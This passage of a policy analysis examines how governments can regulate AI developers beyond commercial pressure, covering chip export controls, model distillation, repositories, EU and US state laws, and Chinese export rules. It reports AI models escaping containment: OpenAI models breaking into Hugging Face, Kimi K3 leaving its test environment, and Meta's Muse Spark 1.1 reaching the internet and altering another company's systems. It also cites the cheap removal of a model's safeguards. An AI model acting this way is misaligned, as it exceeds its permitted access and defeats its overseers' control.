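The value of h is a guess. Weaker safety practices and unmonitored copies would raise it. But the closed laboratories would keep improving their models over the year, and the newer models might be more dangerous than anything the open-weight developers had reached, which would make every share in the table too high. The longer lags also fit better here because they allow for unreleased models. A share between almost nothing and a third is therefore easier to defend than a larger one.

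The recorded incidents fit this estimate. The models that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which depends on paying customers and outside investors and ranks second on the safety index. Developers under such commercial pressure may therefore account for most of the risk of losing control, at least at first.

### Use by states

Governments can use AI to spy on people, attack other countries' networks or fight wars. Commercial pressure was never likely to prevent this, because the customer may be a government that wants the model for those purposes.

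CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) gives the clearest recent example. The group, which CrowdStrike links to China (hence "Panda"), used DeepSeek together with another company's commercial model. It was already experienced at spying, so the models probably did more to expand its campaign than to give it new abilities. The attack on Taiwan's government could be another example, but the target alone doesn't identify the attacker.

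How much of the risk comes from insulated developers depends on which state is using the models. A government without a frontier laboratory can download GLM-5.3 and run it where no foreign company can monitor or stop its use. Insulated developers would supply most of the models such a government could use freely. China can download the same models and also pressure the companies that make them, as the military project with four Chinese developers' models suggests. The most capable closed laboratories are in the United States, so if the US government misused AI, the models would probably come from companies that face a good deal of commercial pressure over their other business.

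An average across these governments would have to weigh American uses against Chinese ones, and people disagree about which of those are harmful at all. For state use, it makes more sense to ask which developers could refuse a government. Anthropic could at least publicly dispute military use with the Pentagon, while Z.ai can't refuse anything to a government that already has its models' weights.

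### Should Google, Meta and xAI count?

The estimates so far count companies with captive distribution on the closed side. These companies are also insulated, though in a different way, and counting them as insulated changes some totals greatly. In spring 2026, no open-weight model had scored above 155 on Epoch's index. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had models that did, and two of those four companies have captive distribution.

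| Measure | Open-weight developers' share | Share with captive-distribution companies added |
|---|---|---|
| The four leading developers on Epoch's index | 0% | 50% (Google and Meta) |
| The same four, weighted by their shortfall on the safety index | 0% | 59% |
| Training computing of seven developers | 5% | 84% (xAI) |
| Simulated attacks, with 5% getting past closed safeguards and equal attempts | 75% | 84% |

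The second row weights each company by the gap between its safety index score and the highest possible score, 4.3. Google's weight is 2.29 and Meta's is 2.98, compared with 2.02 for OpenAI and 1.64 for Anthropic. Leaving Google out of the insulated group lowers the group's share in this row from 59% to 33%. The last row assumes that a third of the attempts on closed models go to the three companies. The computing row depends almost entirely on xAI, because Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is so large and the seven developers don't include Google or Meta.

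The share of loss-of-control risk that comes from insulated developers therefore depends more on whether Google is counted among them than on whether open-weight models are four or eight months behind. Google is only partly insulated, and its safety practices rank third. Including it makes the insulated group look much more powerful, but isn't evidence that insulation made Google careless.

Google, unlike a developer that has published its model's weights, can change or withdraw a model after releasing it, and American and European authorities can order it to. Google's share of the risk is therefore easier to reduce than an equal share from an open-weight developer.

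## What can governments do about developers outside their reach?

The US government can order Google to withdraw a model, but it has no such authority over Z.ai in Beijing. It has to act on something Z.ai depends on, or on companies that do business in America. Chinese developers need chips and training data, and many people get Chinese models through an American repository or cloud company. Some businesses that build products with those models are also American.

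### Chips

Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months. China can't yet make enough of them, and because chips have to be shipped, a government has some chance of stopping them. American suppliers need a licence to send the most advanced ones to any company headquartered in China or to its subsidiaries abroad. The House Select Committee on China argues that these shortages leave Chinese developers dependent on foreign cloud computing, and that gaps in policy and enforcement have kept the United States from making full use of that dependence.

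The United States both loosened and tightened its policy on chip exports in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), buyers must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, an outside laboratory must check every shipment, and applicants must list remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places.

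Chinese companies that couldn't import chips had been able to rent them in data centres abroad. The department tightened its policy on 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that supplies a lot of computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Unless the buyer's parent company is American, it also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks buyers are especially likely to pass them on. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

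Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the new rule's threshold as 12 million units of processing performance. This is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

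Developers can still do a good deal of training below that limit. Suppose that each of 750 H100s performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. Together they perform

750 × 400 trillion × 86,400 seconds = about 0.026 trillion trillion operations a day

Training Z.ai's GLM-4.7 took an estimated 4.4 trillion trillion operations, so the company could complete a run of that size in about 170 days without anyone needing a licence. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 500 trillion trillion, would take more than 50 years. The rule is a much bigger obstacle to the largest training runs than to runs of the size Chinese developers have managed with so far.

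### Smuggling and its effect on the chip controls

A licence requirement works only if suppliers know who will use the chips and report it honestly. The November rule applies when the supplier knows that the chips will serve a Chinese company above the limit, so Chinese customers have a reason to conceal themselves by using intermediaries. The rule obliges data centres to find out who owns their customers, and it also covers data centres that later change how they use their chips. For example, an online retailer's product recommendation system needs no licence, but the operator would need one before using the same chips to train models for a large Chinese developer.

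Public evidence of evasion consists mostly of accusations and investigations. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. The department restricted exports to Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on 23 November, after months of delay and a public scandal. A company that expects enforcement to take this long may decide evasion is worth the risk.

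The controls have had some effect. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newest chips in an Indonesian data centre. The News International also reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a 3-trillion-parameter model, in November, and that the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Z.ai released the much smaller GLM-5.4 in the meantime. But other American measures had held up GLM-5.5 before the rule took effect, so the rule can't explain the whole delay.

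Rhodium Group estimates how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Under the first, Chinese firms could rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Under the second, the United States would enforce its controls strictly and stop licensing the H200, an Nvidia chip it now allows some Chinese buyers to import.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
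|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle somewhere between the two.

A twelvefold advantage in computing power produces a smaller advantage in capability. Kimi K2.5, for instance, matched Grok 4 six months later with a tiny fraction of its computing power. Strict export controls would probably make Chinese developers take longer to catch up, giving software makers more time to fix flaws before a downloadable model can exploit them. They might also encourage China to make better chips. Stout cites a study which found that a 2007 American rule on exports to China cut imports of the targeted goods at first, but led the affected Chinese firms to do more research and file more patents.

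The controls give developers no reason to be more careful with the chips they have. Z.ai can't obtain more chips by testing its models more thoroughly, and a laboratory that is short of them may well cut safety tests before training. The controls could even insulate developers further from commercial pressure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, attributes China's preference for open weights partly to the controls. A developer with too few chips to serve many customers can still reach them by publishing its model's weights and letting other companies run it. It then earns less from its users and has less to lose if they leave.

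### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with goods, software or technology without a licence. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, when the Commerce Department accused it of helping to modernise China's armed forces. The company has still sold shares in Hong Kong and trained GLM-5.3 since then.

American exporters already need a licence to send advanced chips to any Chinese company, listed or not, so listing Z.ai added restrictions mainly on more ordinary supplies. Until November, it could rent chips abroad. The list also restricts what Americans send to Z.ai, not what they take from it. As Stout points out, Americans may still download a listed company's models, and the export rules mostly don't cover software that anyone can obtain freely.

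A listed company may also try to buy through an affiliate with a different name. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it then suspended that extension for a year, until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

The list might do more as a threat to companies that aren't on it yet. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that developers who stole American intellectual property by copying models could face sanctions or listing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had listed nobody for this by mid-October. The threat of listing can therefore still influence Moonshot, but not Z.ai, which is already on the list. Threatening to list companies for copying or military ties also gives neither company a reason to strengthen its safeguards. To give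 them one, the United States would have to announce that it will list developers for releasing dangerous models without adequate tests and remove those that improve.

### Copying the outputs of American models

Developers can make up for a shortage of chips through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers or task demonstrations. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked.

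Distillation is legal and common, including outside China. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their outputs to train competing models, and American officials accuse Chinese developers of evading these restrictions with fake accounts and hidden connections. Bot Mutiny reports that three US security agencies named six leading Chinese developers in a joint advisory on 8 September. That month, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. A Chinese government spokesman called earlier accusations groundless, according to the technology policy news site Broadband Breakfast.

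Closed developers can do more than governments to prevent copying of their models, because they see who opens accounts, how customers pay and which questions they ask. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, because such edits had helped copiers extract the model's reasoning. It also separated its older models from its newer ones more strictly. No regulator had to order these changes, because a developer loses sales when rivals give away copies of its abilities.

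Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian copiers of AI models and consider sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously supported a similar measure in April. The United States has also asked China to help. In July, Chinese regulators told American officials they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but they defended distillation as a standard technique and promised nothing specific.

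The effect of these measures depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, but two people who know the developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models and that losing all access would put them about nine months behind. If that is accurate, blocking distillation completely would extend the American lead by three to six months.

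A complete block on copying is unlikely. Anthropic can close an account, but the developer copying its model can open another through a reseller and still use the answers it has already collected. Chinese developers also buy training data legally. The congressional report cites a *Forbes* estimate that American data-labelling firms, which pay people to write and check examples for AI models, sell Chinese developers about $500 million of data a year. A government could reach those firms more easily than it could reach Moonshot, though firms in other countries might replace them as suppliers.

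### Repositories, cloud companies and deployers

Once a developer has published a model, the companies that distribute or use it become more important to governments than the developer. Repositories, other third-party hosts and deployers (companies such as Airbnb that build the model into their own products) often have staff, money and customers in countries whose courts have jurisdiction over them.

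The best time for a repository to act is before it makes the files public. A law could require it to hold a very capable new model for a few weeks while CAISI or another tester examined it. But developers outside America could publish elsewhere. Alibaba, for instance, runs its own repository in China, and one person who downloads a model there can share copies with everyone else.

Even when copies exist elsewhere, a repository can remove the model from its own site. This would make the model harder to find, and most companies would stop using a product they could get only from an illegal source, but it would not stop a determined criminal. A repository can also delete altered versions whose makers have trained the safeguards out. Criminals would then need the skill and money to remove the safeguards themselves. They might not need much, since the congressional investigators estimated that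 removing them from one Z.ai model cost $4,400.

Cloud companies have more lasting influence because the best open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, which take up 750 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least ten, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. GLM-5.5 would need about 38. Most people who want to run such a model have to rent the chips or pay a host to run it. But users can compress the weights to roughly half that size, and small models run on a laptop, so a duty on cloud companies would not cover those uses.

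The duty could be strict for a host that runs the model, because it receives every request and can filter requests, keep records and close accounts, just as Anthropic can with Claude. A company that only rents out computers usually doesn't see what its customers ask a model to do, but it can check who they are and respond to reports of an attack. The South Korean banks' attacker probably used a reseller, which might have noticed the attack if the law had required it to monitor its service. But an attacker can use a host in another country or hijack a customer's cloud account.

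Stout argues that firms that provide access to models are often the "least-cost avoiders", economists' term for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The argument is mainly about closed developers and their own services, but it also supports duties on companies that host other people's models. Under such duties, though, a cautious host might refuse to help defenders with an investigation like Hugging Face's.

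Deployers already have commercial and legal reasons to care about what their products do. If a travel company's chatbot gives false advice, customers can complain or sue even if the model's developer is in Beijing. A deployer can test a model it downloads, add filters or switch to another model. These precautions protect the deployer's customers, but they don't affect someone who downloads the same model to write attack code, because that person is both the user and the deployer.

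### Should the American safety review cover open-weight models?

The Trump administration runs a voluntary review of highly capable models before their release. The public knows little about it. Bot Mutiny reports that the government found 30 records in response to a lawsuit and refused to release any of them, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July 2026. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the review voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse may face export controls or other measures. MacCarthy also says the review apparently excludes open-weight models.

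MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in response to distillation. The two organisations campaigned against this, arguing that open models help competition and let businesses adapt AI to their own needs. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the spread of such models because it sells chips to the many companies that run them.

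As a result, an American company with a closed model may face a review that a Chinese company with a similar downloadable model does not. *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* complained about this in July, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which the essay described as about as dangerous as American models that had gone through official checks. Government tests later showed that Kimi K3 was well behind the best of those models at hacking, but GLM-5.3 has since made the complaint more convincing.

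MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants them to go through the same review, and would eventually make the review compulsory. MacCarthy first argues that publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model safer. Kimi K3 left its test environment, as closed models have done. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If it does, the rules would apparently let it avoid the review for a model that may be just as capable and that it can't withdraw later.

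The reviewers could assess open-weight models with their safeguards removed, to judge whether a model is safe to publish in the form that criminals will use. This would answer the common objection that the review is pointless because users can strip out whatever safeguards the reviewers approve. It would be a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or further training. MacCarthy's answer understates the difference, because a closed developer can notice the abuse and close the account.

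MacCarthy would also ban models that fail. Peng, who reports on Chinese AI, objects that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy compares this objection to the argument that if guns were illegal, only outlaws would have them. Most people get a model from a repository or run it on rented computers, and American law can reach many of the companies that provide these services. A ban would push the model into the hidden markets where stolen credit cards are sold.

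The comparison with guns works for people who would get a model only if doing so were easy. It works less well for organised criminals and foreign governments, since copying a model costs almost nothing, unlike making another gun. MacCarthy accepts that the United States can't easily reach hosts and users abroad, and recommends co-operation with China for that reason.

A ban could also fail in court. Stout notes that the US emergency-powers law exempts "informational materials", and that courts relied on this exemption in 2020 to block parts of the restrictions on TikTok. Someone would probably argue that the exemption also covers a free model file. Stout expects courts to be less likely to block restrictions on services and transactions, such as a ban on government purchases or an order like the one against the Russian software company Kaspersky.

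Stout also rejects the aim of a ban, arguing that it would protect a few American companies from competition and deprive small organisations of cheap tools for detecting fraud and attacks. Stout thinks closed laboratories should first secure their own services, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Moonshot allegedly used fraudulent access to Anthropic's service to copy its model. These are good reasons to regulate closed developers more strictly, but they don't justify letting an American company publish a model permanently without the tests it would need for a closed one.

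The review would achieve most with American open-weight models, because the government could ask Meta to delay a release before anyone had downloaded the model. Reviewers might start on a Chinese model only after its release. MacCarthy suggests making a review a condition of access to the American market, which would also strengthen the United States in talks with China. But Airbnb and DoorDash pay Chinese developers nothing for the models they use, so losing such users would cost the developers little money at present. The loss would matter more to Chinese officials who want their country's models to have international influence, or to developers that start charging companies for their weights.

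### The House recommendations and American open models

The congressional report on Chinese models makes 12 recommendations, which the House Homeland Security Committee groups under five headings: build an American alternative, know which models are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying, and set lasting rules with allies. Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe the main ones.

| Recommendation | Who would have to act | Likely effect on a Chinese developer |
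|---|---|---|
| Ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with few exceptions | Government agencies and their suppliers | Loses users, most of whom pay it nothing |
| Ban them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure | Operators of services such as power and water | The same |
| Create a standard for recording where models come from, and a list of the AI components in each product | Companies that build or sell products with AI | Its name, and so its record, becomes visible to customers |
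| Test Chinese models systematically | US government | Faces more publicity about weaknesses |
| Support American open-weight models | US government and American developers | Faces more competition |

The list of components would tell users whose models they rely on, which the other measures don't do. Cursor's users, for example, would have known from the start that they were relying on Moonshot. With the list, a hospital could ask its supplier to replace a model that had done badly in CAISI's tests. This would give the supplier a reason to prefer careful developers, though losing the supplier would matter to a developer only if it earned money from the supplier or cared about its own reputation.

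The bans would make American networks less dependent on Chinese models. The committees compare these models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. But the recommendations mostly address risks to the organisations that run Chinese models, rather than risks from other people using them. If a contractor stops using GLM-5.3, for example, attackers can still use it against a power company.

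Businesses also need something to switch to. In the ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Congress has begun work on the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of those from foreign adversaries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, dismisses the bill as a product of anxiety about competition. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that committees had approved that summer had reached the House floor.

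The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that Congress protect leading laboratories from antitrust law if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories want this protection because antitrust law limits co-operation between competitors, and they want to work together against security threats and distillation.

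This could give ordinary businesses a better-tested choice, and the evaluation would happen before anyone had a copy. It would do little about misuse, because a criminal can pick whichever available model has the weakest safeguards. If an American release were more capable than the best Chinese one, it could make attackers stronger. The evaluators would therefore have to judge what each model adds to those already in circulation, and be free to refuse its release.

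### What European and American state laws require

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Most open-weight developers have light duties. A developer that uses a free and open licence and doesn't charge for the model has to publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, but can skip most of the technical documentation. It may lose this exemption if its licence makes large commercial users negotiate separate terms, as some new Chinese licences do.

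The exemption also disappears if a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, just as a closed developer must. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10 trillion trillion operations. California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher, and so does New York's RAISE Act. Epoch AI's estimates of training computing show how these thresholds would apply to some recent models:

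| Model | Training computing (trillion trillion operations) | Above the EU threshold of 10? | Above the state threshold of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 66 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 33 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 15 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 5.8 | No | No |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 4.4 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | No | No |

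All three open-weight models are below both thresholds, although Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4. A threshold based on computing power works well for developers that reach a level of ability first, but it tends to miss those that catch up with less computing power. Bigger successors such as GLM-5.5 may exceed the European threshold. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users, and the published tests of GLM-5.3's hacking skills would be an obvious basis for designating that model.

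The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum raises the maximum fine for developers with low revenue. For Z.ai, 3% of 2025 revenue would have been about $3 million, while €15 million was roughly a sixth of that year's revenue.

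Collecting the fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, and withdrawing the model from the market doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. The Commission has more power over European businesses that use the model. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product in the EU takes over the developer's duties if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market. A company that retrains a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original also becomes responsible for its own version. These rules don't affect someone who downloads a model for private use.

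California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets developers' duties by revenue as well as computing power. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 100 trillion trillion operations. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents, but the law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

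Meta, Google and xAI can ignore a good deal of commercial pressure, but they can't avoid SB 53 by pointing to low AI revenue, because the law also counts their affiliates' revenue. Meta and Google are far above the limit, and xAI and X together earned $3.2 billion in 2025. A separate laboratory with few sales could still avoid the law, even if it had a generous backer.

New York originally had a better test for that case. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. The state has since replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue limit. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. DeepSeek, which has just raised 105.5 billion yuan, could spend many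 times $100 million on training before its revenue reached the new limit.

Z.ai may soon exceed the revenue limit. Its 2025 revenue was about $100 million, but at its August 2026 rate of $133 million a month, it would bring in about $667 million in the last five months of 2026 alone. It would then count as a large developer in 2027 if it also trained a model above the computing threshold, which is about 23 times the computing used to train GLM-4.7.

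## Will their own governments restrain them, alone or by agreement?

The Chinese government has powers over Z.ai that no customer, investor or foreign regulator has. It can require a licence for a new model, send inspectors to the company's offices, forbid a release, and detain managers who ignore the order. It can also act before anyone has downloaded the model, the only time such powers are fully effective on open weights.

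A rich backer can cover a company's losses but offers its managers little protection from prison. The developers that customers influence least may therefore be among the easiest for their own government to control, if its officials want to.

### China's rules for AI services

China already makes developers deal with officials before they launch a chatbot. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could sway public opinion must assess its security and file details of its algorithm. Regulators can inspect the service and ask the company to explain its training data. Under the national standard for the assessment, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

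The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to research or to services offered only abroad. Much of the standard concerns political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could meet it and still be good at writing code for cyberattacks.

Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (July 2026) noted that no Chinese rule gave regulators a standard way to block a model before its release or to decide who could use it. The filing rules are consistent with this because they govern the chatbot that Z.ai offers to Chinese users, not the files it posts in a public repository.

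### From the July talks to the October draft

By then the Chinese government was discussing how to fill that gap. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) adds that they covered who may fund Chinese AI start-ups and whether to treat leaks of AI technology as national security offences.

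TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* describes a three-tier scheme that a panel of Chinese legal scholars had suggested. Developers would make a simple filing for basic tools and undergo a security review for stronger models. They would have to keep the most sensitive models inside China, so they could not publish those models' weights. Officials had made no decision at that point.

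On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions. Companies can still export a restricted technology if they meet the conditions. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the restrictions could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities. The draft treats the ways in which a Chinese model can reach foreigners very differently:

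| How the technology leaves China | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| People abroad use the model through a website, an app or a connection to the developer's servers | No export control |
| People abroad download weights that are already public | Exempt |
| A developer publishes new weights | Simplified licence |
| A developer installs a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad | Export control applies |
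| A developer exports the core technology of a model trained on sensitive national data, or an agent built for national defence | Ban |

The ministries took comments until 15 November. One part, a duty to register certain technology transfers in advance, took effect at once, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On 22 October, six days after the duty began, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration for publishing models openly and licensing them abroad. This suggests that registering is quick and probably doesn't involve long tests for dangerous abilities.

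*China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) also describes the licence for open releases as automatic. In trade law, officials grant an automatic licence to anyone who applies properly, so the Chinese government would learn what Z.ai was about to publish but have no power to refuse. If the final rules make the licence merely simpler to obtain, officials could still be free to refuse it.

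The 2-trillion-parameter threshold is also a poor measure of danger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds the threshold, although it never achieved arbitrary code execution in the American and British tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, so it would need a licence only if officials judged its abilities world-leading. Officials would need tests to judge that, and the filing system wasn't designed to provide them.

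### Does China want safety or an advantage?

Chinese officials give safety as one reason for considering limits on AI exports. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) cites the commerce ministry's concern that people could use AI to write malicious code and attack critical infrastructure. A government that only wanted to keep its technology from rivals might say the same, so the measures it adopts are better evidence of its motives. A measure meant to prevent misuse should make it harder for criminals to get help from a model, wherever they live.

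| Measure | Does it make misuse harder? | Does it help China keep an advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment | Somewhat, for users in China | Hardly |
| Approval for AI staff to travel abroad | Hardly | Yes |
| Limits on who may fund start-ups | No | Yes |
| Heavier penalties for leaks and theft | Yes, if they keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands | Yes |
| Keeping the most sensitive models in China | Yes abroad, but much less at home | Yes |
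| Offering models online instead of exporting them | Yes, because the developer can monitor users | Yes, because the weights stay in China |

The travel limits are the clearest case of protecting an advantage. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that agencies had begun requiring approval for foreign trips by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. This can stop a researcher from taking valuable knowledge to a competitor, but it does nothing about a criminal who downloads the model the researcher built. The limits also show how far the state can reach into companies in which it owns few or no shares.

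The draft's treatment of open releases is harder to explain by either motive. Alibaba might need a full licence to install a very large model on the servers of a bank in Singapore, but it would get the simpler procedure if it published the same model for everyone, including criminals. A government worried mainly about misuse would do the reverse, and one worried mainly about losing its technology would restrict both. The most likely explanation is that officials also want Chinese models to spread, in keeping with the state's policy of building international influence through open-source AI.

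China has a selfish reason to prevent misuse. Trivium China warns that if a Chinese company published a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, Americans without access to the best American models could use it to attack China. Attackers could also use it against other countries, which would then blame China. The risk of attacks on China gives officials a reason to withhold the weights of the most capable models even if they don't care what happens to foreigners.

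A government's motive for restraining developers may matter less than what it does. If China kept its best weights at home purely to stay ahead, criminals abroad would lose access to them too. People abroad could still use the models online, but the developer could close the accounts of those who abused them. Users abroad would also have to pay, so the developer would have more revenue to lose and would feel more commercial pressure. But a rule meant to protect an advantage would probably last only as long as the advantage did, and it would give officials no reason to test what people in China could do with the model.

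### The order that took two American models offline

The United States has most clearly demonstrated a home government's power over a frontier model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the Commerce Department had ordered it to stop giving anyone outside the country access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. American export rules extended the order to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). To comply fully, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, and it suspended both models for everyone.

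The department cited national security and later lifted the restrictions, according to Chan. By the test applied to China's measures, the order also looks more like protecting an advantage than preventing misuse, because it distinguished between users by nationality. An American fraudster could have kept access while a Japanese hospital lost it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted by Gordon, called it the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a model by users' nationality.

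The order worked quickly because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were closed models. One company controlled all access, and it had American managers, offices and bank accounts. Customers had no copies they could run themselves. At about the same time, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with weights that anyone could download. If China had sent Z.ai the same order a week later, the company could have deleted its files and shut down its own service, but everyone who had downloaded the model could have kept using it.

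The difference also helped Z.ai commercially. The company said publicly that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", and its shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after Anthropic's announcement. The release of GLM-5.2 probably explains some of this, but a foreign company that had just lost access to a model also had reason to want one that no government could take away. Switching would also save money, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50.

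A government that uses its power abruptly can therefore push users towards developers it can't control. Here it restrained the company that ranked first on the safety index, while the voluntary American review apparently doesn't cover open weights. A narrower order, with published reasons and some warning, might have driven away fewer users.

### What the United States and China have agreed

If the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint will only help the other, they might do better to agree on it. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

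*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official statements, which are nearly identical. Neither statement commits a government to test, delay or withhold any model. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

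Progress since then has been modest:

- On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries were still establishing the warning channel.
- On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to co-ordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control.
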